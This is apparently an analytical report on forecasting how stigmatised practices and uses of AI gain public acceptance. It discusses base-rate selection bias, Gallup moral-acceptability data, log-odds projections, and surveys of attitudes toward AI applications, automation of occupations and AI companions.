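Laws and familiarity usually change opinion by a few points, and nobody knows in advance how much of either a new practice will get. Forecasters therefore tend to rely on base rates from past cases. Some of the choices involved in finding a base rate can change a forecast from two decades to two centuries.

### Which cases get onto the list

Selection bias is the error that comes from studying cases picked for how they turned out. Suppose that people looked down on 100 practices in 1950 and now accept 30 of them. A writer looking for precedents will easily think of 20 of those 30, because people now do them openly, and of perhaps five of the other 70. The writer would then estimate that 80% of the practices became accepted (20 of 25), when the true figure is 30%.

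Genetically modified food seldom appears among the precedents. When companies brought it to market in the 1990s, the strength of public opposition surprised both the industry and policymakers, and the resulting mistrust has not fully gone away 30 years later, according to *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025). Many people still oppose the technology absolutely on moral grounds, although they understand very little about it. A forecast based on online dating would have predicted that genetically modified food would be accepted by about 2015.

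Nuclear power spread much further before opposition slowed it. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reports that many countries have blocked or discouraged new plants, in some cases at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Korzekwa is not neutral, since he thinks public support for those rules is badly mistaken, but the ban and the high costs are not in dispute.

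His account of the costs matters for any forecast that expects objections to fade as a technology improves. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. If that fraction had been 20%, three doublings would have roughly halved the cost. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of plants, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply and safely. Objections about performance can fade only if engineers can improve the technology, and strong early opposition can prevent that. After Chernobyl, much of the public concluded that nuclear power should be abolished, though the accident could equally have been an argument for better reactors.

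The outcome also depends on the country. Building a nuclear plant is much more acceptable in France than in Italy, so nuclear power would count as a success in a list of French cases but not in a list of Italian ones.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, the research group where Korzekwa worked, collects cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because it would harm other people. One is geoengineering, such as dispersing aerosols in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Korzekwa puts the potential benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion, yet climate scientists and activists have largely prevented even research on it. Another is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines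 forward by more than a month, but the first one for covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

These cases are a useful corrective, but they can't supply a base rate, because AI Impacts chose them for having been held back. Adding them to a list of successes wouldn't supply one either, since nobody knows what proportion of each kind the compilers found. Some may not be examples of restraint. Korzekwa says his main doubt is whether anyone in particular stood to gain. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for instance, would have gone to the general public as better health, and a company shows little restraint when it forgoes a benefit it couldn't have profited from.

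Histories of AI are open to the same error. Chappidi and Singh (2026) point out in *To Build or Not to Build* that research on responsible AI mostly examines systems already in use, while outsiders see little of the earlier decisions about whether to build them. Future studies of which AI uses became accepted will probably leave out those that developers dropped because they expected people to hate them.

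### A count that includes the failures

Gallup's list of moral questions avoids much of this problem. Of its 20 behaviors, 12 had a first reading below 50%. The table groups them by where they started, using the yearly readings that Gallup published in 2023 and its later results:

| First reading | Behaviors | Later passed 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 49% | Doctor-assisted suicide (49%), changing one's gender (46%), having a baby outside marriage (45%), abortion (42%), gay or lesbian relations (40%) | All except changing one's gender |
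| 30% to 39% | Sex between teenagers (32%), cloning animals (31%), pornography (30%) | None |
| Below 15% | Suicide (13%), extramarital affairs (7%), cloning humans (7%), polygamy (7%) | None |

Four of the 12 passed 50%, which is 33%. With so few cases, the raw share is an unreliable guide to the next one. A common adjustment is Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If s cases out of n succeeded, the rule estimates the chance that the next one will succeed as

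(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which amounts to assuming, before looking at any cases, that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 4 successes in 12 cases, it gives a 5/14, or 36%, chance that the next case succeeds. The same assumption gives a 95% range of about 14% to 61% for the underlying success rate, so the count rules out very little. For someone who knows of only one case, a success, the rule gives two in three. Even that is too high for the argument from online dating, because the rule assumes that nobody picked the case for its success.

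The starting level matters more than the adjustment. Four of the five behaviors that began at 40% or higher passed 50%, so Laplace's rule gives a 71% chance for a practice that starts in that range. None of the seven that began lower passed 50%, which gives 11%. For a new practice with 20% support, a forecaster should therefore use a figure closer to 11% than to the 36% for all twelve, though seven cases are few and several of them are extreme.

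Passing 50% is also a weak definition of success. Doctor-assisted suicide started at 49%, well within polling error of a majority, and reached 53% in 2004. Abortion first passed 50% in 2022 and peaked at 54%. Both were back at 49% in 2026. Only gay relations and having a baby outside marriage still have majority approval. Counting those two as the only successes out of 12 gives an estimate of 21% under Laplace's rule. If success means at least 60% in the latest poll, which leaves room for sampling error, only gay relations qualify and the estimate falls to 14%.

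The result also depends on the wording. In the Pew survey that offered "not a moral issue" as an answer, even gambling would count as a failure. Pew Research Center (2026) also asked about "patients choosing to end their lives with the help of a doctor", while Gallup's list says "doctor assisted suicide". Gallup's item has hovered around 50% for 25 years, so a gentler phrase could easily determine which side of the line it falls on.

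### Start dates and unfinished cases

A base rate for how quickly stigmas fade needs a start date, and polls rarely begin when the stigma does. On Gallup's list, the share of Americans who called having a baby outside marriage morally acceptable rose from 45% in 2002 to 51% in 2003. Measured from the first poll, a stigma that had lasted for centuries lost its majority in one year, but only because Gallup began asking when the change was nearly complete.

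Gallup's polling on assisted dying shows how much the starting date can affect estimates of how long acceptance took. Gallup first asked about painlessly ending an incurable patient's life in 1947. Support was 37% in 1950, according to BioEdge (2026), and Gallup did not ask again until 1973, when a majority approved. Majority support therefore took between three and 26 years to form. Someone who looked only at doctor-assisted suicide on the newer list, which starts in 2001, would find that acceptance took three years. The two questions differ, but they are part of the same long debate about whether doctors may help patients die.

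Outcomes that look final can also change. In the United States in the 1900s, electric cars matched their rivals in market share, then declined partly because buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine, according to Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law. A list of failed technologies compiled in 1950 would have included them. Research on geoengineering was close to taboo until 2006, when the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on using aerosols to reduce warming. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

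It is better to count the years during which each behavior could have passed 50% but hadn't yet than to label each one a success or a failure, because some outcomes are still unknown, or "censored" in statistical terms. Changing one's gender has been on Gallup's list only since 2021, so counting it as a failure alongside human cloning, listed since 2001, seems unfair. Leaving out every unfinished case would be worse, because only the successes would remain. Gay relations contribute nine years, from 2001 until 2010, while extramarital affairs contribute 25 and changing one's gender five. The 12 behaviors add up to 190 years, with four crossings, or about 2.1% a year. At that rate, a practice without majority approval has about a 19% chance of gaining it within ten years and a 35% chance within 20.

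This method makes good use of short series, but it treats all 12 behaviors as equally likely to cross in any year, even though one at 48% is more likely to cross than one at 7%. It is most useful when the forecaster knows very little about current opinion on the new practice.

### Projecting a rate forward

Once there is a starting share, a forecaster can use the speed of past cases instead of counting majorities. If acceptance starts at p and its log-odds rise by r each year, the time it takes to reach q is

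years = [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] / r

The log-odds of 50% are zero and those of 20% are −1.386, so a practice that starts at 20% needs 1.386/r years to reach half the population. The rates below come from the surveys and case histories already described:

| Reference class | Log-odds a year | Years from 20% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm's congestion charge, 2005–2011 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Homosexuality, worldwide surveys | 0.065 | 21 |
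| Gay or lesbian relations, US, 2001–2022 | 0.062 | 22 |
| Gay or lesbian relations, US, 2001–2026 | 0.036 | 39 |
| IVF, US, 1978–2024 | 0.024 | 58 |
| Median of Gallup's 20 behaviors | 0.007 | About 200 |
| Cloning humans, US, 2001–2025 | 0.006 | 231 |
| Gambling, US, 2003–2026 | −0.011 | Never |

Every row uses the same formula and starting point, so the forecast depends on the choice of reference class. Two forecasters could agree on all the data and still differ by more than 200 years. The slow projections don't come only from unusual cases, since the median behavior on Gallup's list gives about as long a projection as human cloning.

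Small differences in the data also affect the projections. The 231-year projection for human cloning uses the 2025 reading of 8%. Using the 2026 reading of 9% cuts it to about 127 years, although the difference between the two readings is well within polling error. For gay relations, adding the four years of data after 2022 lengthens the projection from 22 years to 39.

A forecast is more informative if it reports a figure for each class of past cases, rather than an average, and states what would put the new practice in one class or the other. After 21 years, a practice that started at 20% acceptance would be at about 50% if it followed homosexuality and 22% if it followed cloning. The average, 36%, matches neither case. One criterion for choosing between the classes is whether opponents can point to an identifiable victim. Writing down the criteria before looking up any rates makes it harder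 to choose a class because it gives a preferred answer.

The formula can at least identify implausible forecasts. Going from 20% to 60% acceptance in ten years would require a rate of 0.18 a year, almost three times the worldwide rate for acceptance of homosexuality. Among the cases in the table, only Stockholm's congestion charge gained acceptance faster, and that was a local policy that residents experienced every day.

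### How well earlier forecasts did

Experts might be able to choose the right reference class by judgment. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) tested how well social scientists predict changes of this general kind. They ran two tournaments in which teams made monthly predictions about the United States. In the first, 86 teams received data for January 2017 to March 2020 and forecast May 2020 to April 2021. Teams could choose among 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization and bias against Asian Americans and African Americans. Six months later, 120 teams joined a second round with newer data.

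The organizers scored the forecasts by dividing each team's average error by the size of a typical month-to-month change in the past data. If a measure usually moved by two points a month and a team missed by three on average, its score was 1.5. Lower scores were better. They compared the teams with three simple statistical models based on the historical average, a random walk (which predicts no change from the latest reading) and a straight-line trend. They also asked 802 members of the public for forecasts in the first tournament.

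On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the simple models or the public. Teams did better if they had published research on the subject, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. Psychologists' predictions were similarly disappointing in a parallel study, according to PsyPost.

The tournaments covered only a year, during the covid pandemic, which no team could have prepared for using its data. Opinions seldom move far in a year, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. The result is a good reason to distrust confident short-term predictions, including those by experts. It is weaker evidence about 20-year forecasts, because a slow trend has time to add up.

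The Stockholm group's forecasts are a closer match for moral acceptability. In their study of how American opinion will change, Strimling and colleagues published predictions for 102 opinions at two-year intervals to 2030. They calculated the yearly change in log-odds as about 0.24 times an opinion's argument advantage, so an opinion with an advantage of 0.25 should gain 0.06 a year. They compared this method with two simpler ones, which assumed either no change or a continuation of the past trend. The table gives the typical error of each, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared error:

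| | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 opinions, predicted from 2010 to 2018 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 60 opinions, predicted from 2018 to 2021 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The first row is a reconstruction made after the fact, and the second is a real forecast. That forecast beat the assumption of no change by a small but statistically significant margin, but did no better than extending the trend. It got the direction right for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for the trend and 50% for guessing.

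Some of the error came from causes outside the theory. The survey had switched from interviews in people's homes to a questionnaire that most people filled in online, and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The researchers also found large errors on questions about race, police violence and free speech for extremists, which they linked to the protests after George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol. Without 14 such questions, the forecast got the direction right 76% of the time. But the researchers chose to exclude those questions after seeing the results, and a forecaster can't know in advance which questions to leave out.

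The declines since 2022 are a harder test. Gallup's questions differ from those behind the forecasts, so only the direction of change can be compared. If the theory is right, acceptance of gay relations should have kept rising, but it fell. Acceptance of the death penalty should have declined, and it did, though within polling error. The larger problem is that nearly every behavior on the list lost acceptance at once, while arguments that never change should raise acceptance of some behaviors and lower it for others.

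Strimling and colleagues could reply that such setbacks are temporary. That defense is fair if it leads to a prediction that can be checked. If the decline stopped in 2026 and acceptance of gay relations then rose by 0.06 a year in log-odds, it would return from 62% to its 2022 peak of 71% in about 2033. If acceptance has barely moved by then, the claim that arguments win in the long run will look much weaker.

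### Testing a technology before it arrives

Researchers can simulate a new technology and see how people react, instead of looking for a past case that resembles it. Rahwan and colleagues call this "science fiction science". They place participants in controlled versions of a possible future and measure their attitudes and behavior. This may help with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that society can shape a technology most easily when it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects.

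Their main example is the driverless car. From 2016, the three researchers and their colleagues asked people how such a car should behave if it could not avoid killing someone. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy one that protected its passengers. A historical analogy would probably not have revealed this conflict, because no earlier vehicle made such choices. The Moral Machine, a later online experiment, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. The researchers say this work informed policy recommendations and some later legislation.

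The simulations vary in realism. The simplest is a written description, so participants have to imagine the rest, sometimes drawing on films and novels. Others have used mock-ups of apps, virtual reality, or people secretly playing the part of a chatbot that nobody could yet build. In one study, participants took orders from a robot boss whose decisions the experimenters controlled.

Rahwan and colleagues identify three ways in which the results can mislead:

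- Participants may misjudge how they would feel. The Huntington's test is a warning here, since far fewer people took it than had said they would.
- The real technology may differ from the simulation. Twenty years ago, surveys asked people about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds, and the technology did not develop in that direction.
- Society may change in the meantime. The covid pandemic, for example, made people more accepting of care robots.

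They advise researchers to study technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, to focus on effects that appear quickly, and to avoid inventions that would change almost everything at once. For AI, they recommend testing narrow applications, such as a system that decides which patients need treatment first. They also worry that technology companies may increasingly run these experiments themselves and have little reason to publish the results. If companies publish only the encouraging results, the evidence will again suffer from selection bias.

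The method is of limited use for forecasting normalization because it can't easily capture changes that take years. Rahwan and colleagues say that an experiment could measure how acceptable people find it to choose an embryo for its traits, but could hardly show how years of such choices would change the stigma attached to the traits parents avoid. An experiment can therefore improve the starting share in a projection, but the yearly rate still has to come from past cases. Experiments can also help separate performance objections from principle objections, if researchers ask some participants to assume that the technology works perfectly.

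## Which uses of AI people accept now, and why

Any projection of AI's acceptance has to start from the share of people who accept it now, and that share depends heavily on what pollsters ask about. Most Americans are uneasy about AI in general and have not warmed to it as its use has spread. But they accept many specific uses, such as drafting emails and spotting fraud, and strongly reject others.

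### Opinion of AI in general

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The results, from Pew Research Center (2026), are:

| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
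| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Concern about AI jumped by 14 points in the eight months after the release of ChatGPT and has barely moved in the three years since. Pew worded the question differently in 2021 but adopted its current wording before the jump, so the change in wording doesn't explain it. The average increase of about three points a year over the whole series is misleading because the rise was not steady.

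Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in early May. In late September, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The pollsters asked different questions, so these figures don't show that the share rose and then fell.

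The gap between the parties may be growing. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans called the pace too fast, whereas YouGov's figures from around the end of May were 71% and 66%. In the Stockholm group's theory, conservatives tend to follow liberals with a delay, so growing worry among Democrats would be a bad sign for acceptance of AI. But Democrats may be reacting to who is in the White House, in which case their worry could fade after an election.

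Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. More people were negative than positive in all five, but the size of the gap depended on the question. In Pew's survey, 52% were mostly concerned, 9% were mostly excited, and 37% chose a middle answer. In a Quinnipiac poll that drew few neutral answers, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. Among people who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's. The middle answer may attract mostly people with a mildly favorable view, though the two questions also differ in other ways.

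Opinions of AI have worsened most among young adults. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Young adults turned against legal sports betting almost as quickly.

### Use has grown anyway

Use of AI became much more common while opinion of it stayed poor. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, and the share who never used it personally fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Weekly use of language models, the systems behind chatbots, rose from 52% of US adults in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. The 52% looks high compared with NORC's figures, probably because the surveys define use differently, but both show use rising.

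People who use AI more do think better of it. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found these views among about 1,300 adults:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 11% | 46% |
| Light users | 15% | 47% |
| Heavy users | 23% | 34% |

Light users were as negative about AI as non-users, so a little experience seems not to change attitudes. Even if every American shared heavy users' views, critics would outnumber admirers by three to two.

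The link between use and approval reverses when we compare groups instead of individuals. Americans under 30 have taken up AI readily, yet in the Annenberg survey 53% of them were negative about it, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. Countries show a similar pattern. People in rich countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful of the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Still, in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

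The people who use AI most may also have the most to lose from it. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study of workers in several countries, found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. In Denmark and especially India, workers who actively used AI saw a greater threat to their own jobs but a smaller one to society. Familiarity can therefore increase one worry while reducing the other, and a poll about "AI" will mix the two.

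### Rating a hundred uses

General polls can't explain why the same person welcomes some uses of AI and objects to others. To find out, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, most of them from the Stockholm group behind moral argument theory, asked 589 Americans to rate items from a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI (*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, 2025). Forty were personal uses, such as letting AI order the groceries, and 40 were organizational uses, such as letting it grade students' work. The other 20 were ways of treating AI, such as insulting a voice assistant.

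Each participant saw 12 uses. For each one, they reported their experience with it, then ticked which of five qualities applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. The researchers had chosen these five from 12 candidates after a pilot study. Participants then rated how acceptable each use was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. Of the 100 uses, 36 had an average rating above 4 and 61 had one below it.

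Here are nine of them, with the share of participants who ticked each quality:

| Use | Acceptability | Risky | Benefit | Dishonest | Unnatural | Less accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 | 0% | 60% | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Help with daily office tasks | 5.88 | 15% | 76% | 8% | 8% | 34% |
| Managing and ordering groceries | 5.74 | 16% | 80% | 0% | 6% | 20% |
| Managing personal finances | 4.25 | 79% | 44% | 1% | 7% | 38% |
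| Making a dating profile more attractive | 3.23 | 19% | 48% | 84% | 35% | 35% |
| An AI version of yourself after death | 2.42 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 92% | 3% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 41% | 46% | 72% |
| Surgery with no human doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 24% | 63% | 49% |
| Decisions about launching nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 38% | 62% | 64% |

Participants rated thanking an AI assistant the most acceptable of all 100 uses and using AI for nuclear launch decisions the least acceptable. About 71 people rated each use, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little. Participants found it acceptable to shut down an AI system that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing (5.24), but they objected to constant rudeness toward a voice assistant (2.82).

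### How well the five qualities predict acceptability

Eriksson and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a use's average rating from the five shares. For the 40 personal uses it is:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risky + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonest − 1.59 × unnatural − 0.11 × less accountable

For grocery ordering, the equation gives a rating of 5.79 (3.90 − 0.17 + 2.18 − 0 − 0.10 − 0.02), and the actual rating was 5.74. For the dating profile, it gives 3.44, and the actual rating was 3.23. If nobody thought the improved profile was dishonest, the equation would give 4.41, which is on the acceptable side. For organizational uses, dishonesty and unnaturalness counted about twice as heavily, reduced accountability became important, and benefit mattered less.

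The researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation to test how well the equation predicted ratings it had not been fitted to. They removed one use from the list, fitted the equation to the other 99, predicted the rating of the missing one, and repeated this for all 100. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average ratings. With only risk and benefit in the equation, the figure fell to 69.6%, so people's judgments involve more than weighing harms against gains.

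The 91.4% probably overstates how well the five qualities predict acceptance, because the same people judged both. Someone who dislikes robot teachers may tick "risky" and "unnatural" just to express that dislike. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by comparing people who found a use acceptable with people who found it unacceptable. The two groups largely agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69 across uses) and agreed fairly well about which were dishonest (0.59) or unnatural (0.55). They hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20), although benefit had the largest weight for personal uses. When the researchers weighted both groups equally in measuring each quality, the qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation. The true figure probably lies between 46.6% and 91.4%, which would still be a good result for five yes-or-no questions.

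The order of the questions may also have lowered the ratings, because participants considered five qualities, four of them bad, just before they judged each use. Rating concerns first had a similar, large effect in the embryo-screening survey by Furrer and colleagues. The ranking of uses is therefore probably more reliable than the number rated below neutral.

Uses that people now rate equally unacceptable may not gain acceptance at the same speed. Participants gave an AI copy of a dead person and AI decisions on asylum cases the same rating, 2.42. They objected to the copy almost entirely because it seemed unnatural, and to the asylum decisions because they seemed risky and left nobody accountable for mistakes. If the Stockholm group's theory is right, the digital copy should gain acceptance faster, because the objection to it is about purity rather than harm or fairness. The complaint that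 IVF was unnatural has faded, which gives that prediction some support, but IVF also had an obvious benefit, and only 20% of participants saw any benefit in the digital copy.

### What the link with experience can show

Participants with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, but the correlation was only 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5% of the variation in acceptance. Experience of a particular use was more closely related to opinion of that use for personal uses, with a typical correlation of 0.34, but not for organizational ones, where it was 0.21.

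Selection could explain these links, as it could for online dating, because people who already like AI may be more likely to use it. The organizational figure is harder to explain this way, because customers seldom choose whether a company's help line uses AI, though enthusiasts may be quicker to notice that it does.

Across uses, the correlation between how much experience the public has of a use and how acceptable it is is much stronger, at about 0.7. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which acceptable uses spread and familiarity then makes them more acceptable. Their data fit that account, but because the survey was taken only once, they fit equally well with acceptance coming first and experience adding nothing. AI assistants for people with cognitive disabilities scored 5.62 for acceptability although almost nobody had experience of them, so some approval comes before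 familiarity, as with IVF. Participants reported more experience of companies replacing a worker with a more efficient AI, but still rated that below neutral, at 3.68.

The record over time also gives the loop little support. If familiarity steadily raised acceptance, opinion of AI in general should have improved as use grew, but it has not. Familiarity may still be raising acceptance of particular uses while news about jobs lowers opinion of AI in general. Separating the two effects would take repeated surveys of the same 100 uses.

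### Which jobs people would give to AI

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested more directly whether a better AI would change people's minds. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants gave two ratings to each occupation they saw, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than humans and at lower cost. The study covered 23,570 pairings of a participant with an occupation, an average of ten occupations per participant and about 25 participants per occupation.

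*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the abstract, gives the main results. With existing AI, the public supported automating 30% of occupations, and with the imagined AI, 58%. These are shares of occupations and not of people, so 58% means that about 545 of the 940 jobs had the public's support. For 12%, or about 113 jobs, participants found automation morally repugnant, meaning wrong in itself whatever its benefits. Friis and Riley measured this with a scale from 1 to 7:

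| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Only about 25 people rated each job, so the order within each column is uncertain, but the gap between the columns is far too large to be due to chance. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, adds artists and funeral directors to the protected jobs. It also reports that 94% to 96% endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work, so people mostly object to AI replacing workers.

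People seem to protect these jobs for different reasons. Therapists and childcare workers give care, and parents may think a child needs to be loved by whoever looks after it. With judges, people are more likely to worry about who is accountable for a decision. Replacing sprinters with faster machines would defeat the purpose of a race. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still watch humans play.

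If the public supports automating at most 58% of jobs and finds it repugnant in 12%, the other 30% are jobs that people would not hand over even to a better and cheaper AI, although they don't find the idea repugnant. They may sympathize with the workers or doubt that such an AI could exist. The occupations that meet resistance also tend to pay more, so if public opinion did protect jobs, it would tend to protect the better-paid ones. Those occupations also employ disproportionate numbers of White and female workers.

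### Choosing precedents by the type of objection

Which past cases a forecaster should compare with a use of AI depends on whether people object to its performance or object on principle. If they object because the technology makes mistakes, good comparisons are 23andMe's health reports, which returned to the market after the company showed they were accurate, and IVF, where the birth of healthy babies eased fears about safety. Acceptance in such cases depends on when the evidence arrives, so a yearly rate of change taken from polls on divorce or gay relations would be the wrong way to predict it.

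If people object to a use of AI on principle, the closest comparisons include kidney sales and human cloning, where objections have been slow to fade, and gay relations, where they faded quickly. Better technology won't remove an objection of principle, but moral arguments and the example of friends can still weaken it, so people may later accept a use they now consider "off-limits regardless of capability."

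The five qualities Eriksson and colleagues measured help show how much of an objection is about performance. In their equation for organizational uses, removing all perceived risk would raise the rating of surgery by an unsupervised robot from 1.90 to about 3.5, still below the neutral point of 4. In the equation for personal uses, it would raise the rating of a robot that cares for children from 1.89 to about 2.8. To reach 4, about 60% of people would also have to see a benefit in robot childcare, where 15% did. These estimates treat correlations as causes, so they are only a rough guide. Objections to dishonesty hardly depend on performance, and a more capable AI might make matters worse by producing a more misleading dating profile.

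People can't always tell whether they object to something on principle or doubt that it works well. Someone who says a machine should never counsel a grieving widow may really doubt that it could comfort her, and may change their mind after seeing it do so. The women in Haire's instant-coffee study apparently did the opposite, complaining about the taste when their objection was one of principle.

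### Why imagined AI is weak evidence

The rise from 30% to 58% shows that beliefs about performance affect what people tell researchers, but not that 58% of occupations will have public support once AI is good enough. Participants rated the same job twice in one sitting, and the only change was that the AI had become better and cheaper. Some may have raised their rating because that seemed the reasonable response. Researchers could reduce this problem by showing each version to a different random half of the sample.

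The scenario also leaves out the consequences. Participants considered one occupation at a time, and someone who approves of replacing file clerks, cashiers and transportation planners has not agreed to replacing the workers in 545 occupations at once. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. If unemployment rose, people who had approved of each replacement might well object to the combined effect.

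As AI improved between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that it performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. If performance were the main obstacle to acceptance, opinion of AI should have improved too. But the share who thought it did more harm than good was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, after a dip to 31% in 2025. This doesn't refute Friis and Riley, because the changes in perceived performance were modest and most people still thought AI did not outperform humans. It does suggest that other worries can cancel out the gains from better performance.

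People may also say they want AI for one thing and use it for another. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) scored 844 work tasks by how much workers wanted to automate them. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. Those workers may have had no suitable tools, or no permission to use them, and usage has changed a great deal since. Still, workers' stated desire for automation would not have predicted where AI spread first.

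People have overestimated how likely they were to take the Huntington's test and underestimated how much they would support Stockholm's congestion charge. Taking the test required them to act, while the charge only required them to tolerate something already in place. For the public, automation at work would mostly be like the charge, because employers would make the decision. That is a reason to think the 58% could be too low. But the prospect of mass layoffs, which the charge did not raise, is a reason to think it could be too high.

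## AI companions

Three years after Dehnert and Van Ouytsel predicted that relationships with AI systems would become more common, survey estimates of the share of people who use an AI companion ranged from 4% to 72%, mostly because the surveys sampled different groups and defined "companion" differently. In the United States, more people think chatbots hurt lonely users than think they help them.

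### How many people use them

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov asked more than 4,000 people whether they used chatbots and, if so, whether they had used one in the past six months for any of seven purposes, one of which was amusing themselves. Anyone who chose at least one purpose was counted as a companion user. One of them wrote, "The idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me."

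Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, give the full results, which make stricter counts possible. The last column multiplies each figure by 27%:

| Purpose in the past six months | Share of companion users | Share of all adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
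| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-playing situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The answers also depended on how the survey asked about friendship. When asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31% of companion users said yes. When the same users could also choose "just a tool" or mostly a tool with some friendly conversation, only 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant.

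Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) used a narrower definition. In its February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 4% had ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five had used them for emotional support or advice, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The 4% is close to the 5% who turned to AI when lonely in the Elon survey, so the two surveys largely agree when they measure the same thing.

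Companion use is higher among the young. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian news report. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, compared with 82% who had used it to look things up and 68% who had asked it for advice. The 33% could include both people who use a companion every night and people who tried one once. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half of those surveyed had used AI at most a few times in the past month, so few of them can have been using a companion daily.

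Two other surveys of young people also produced figures of about a third. The Christian youth organization Young Life found that more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). The 72% figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* and is the share of American teenagers who had tried one at least once. Only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, a category that includes practicing conversation.

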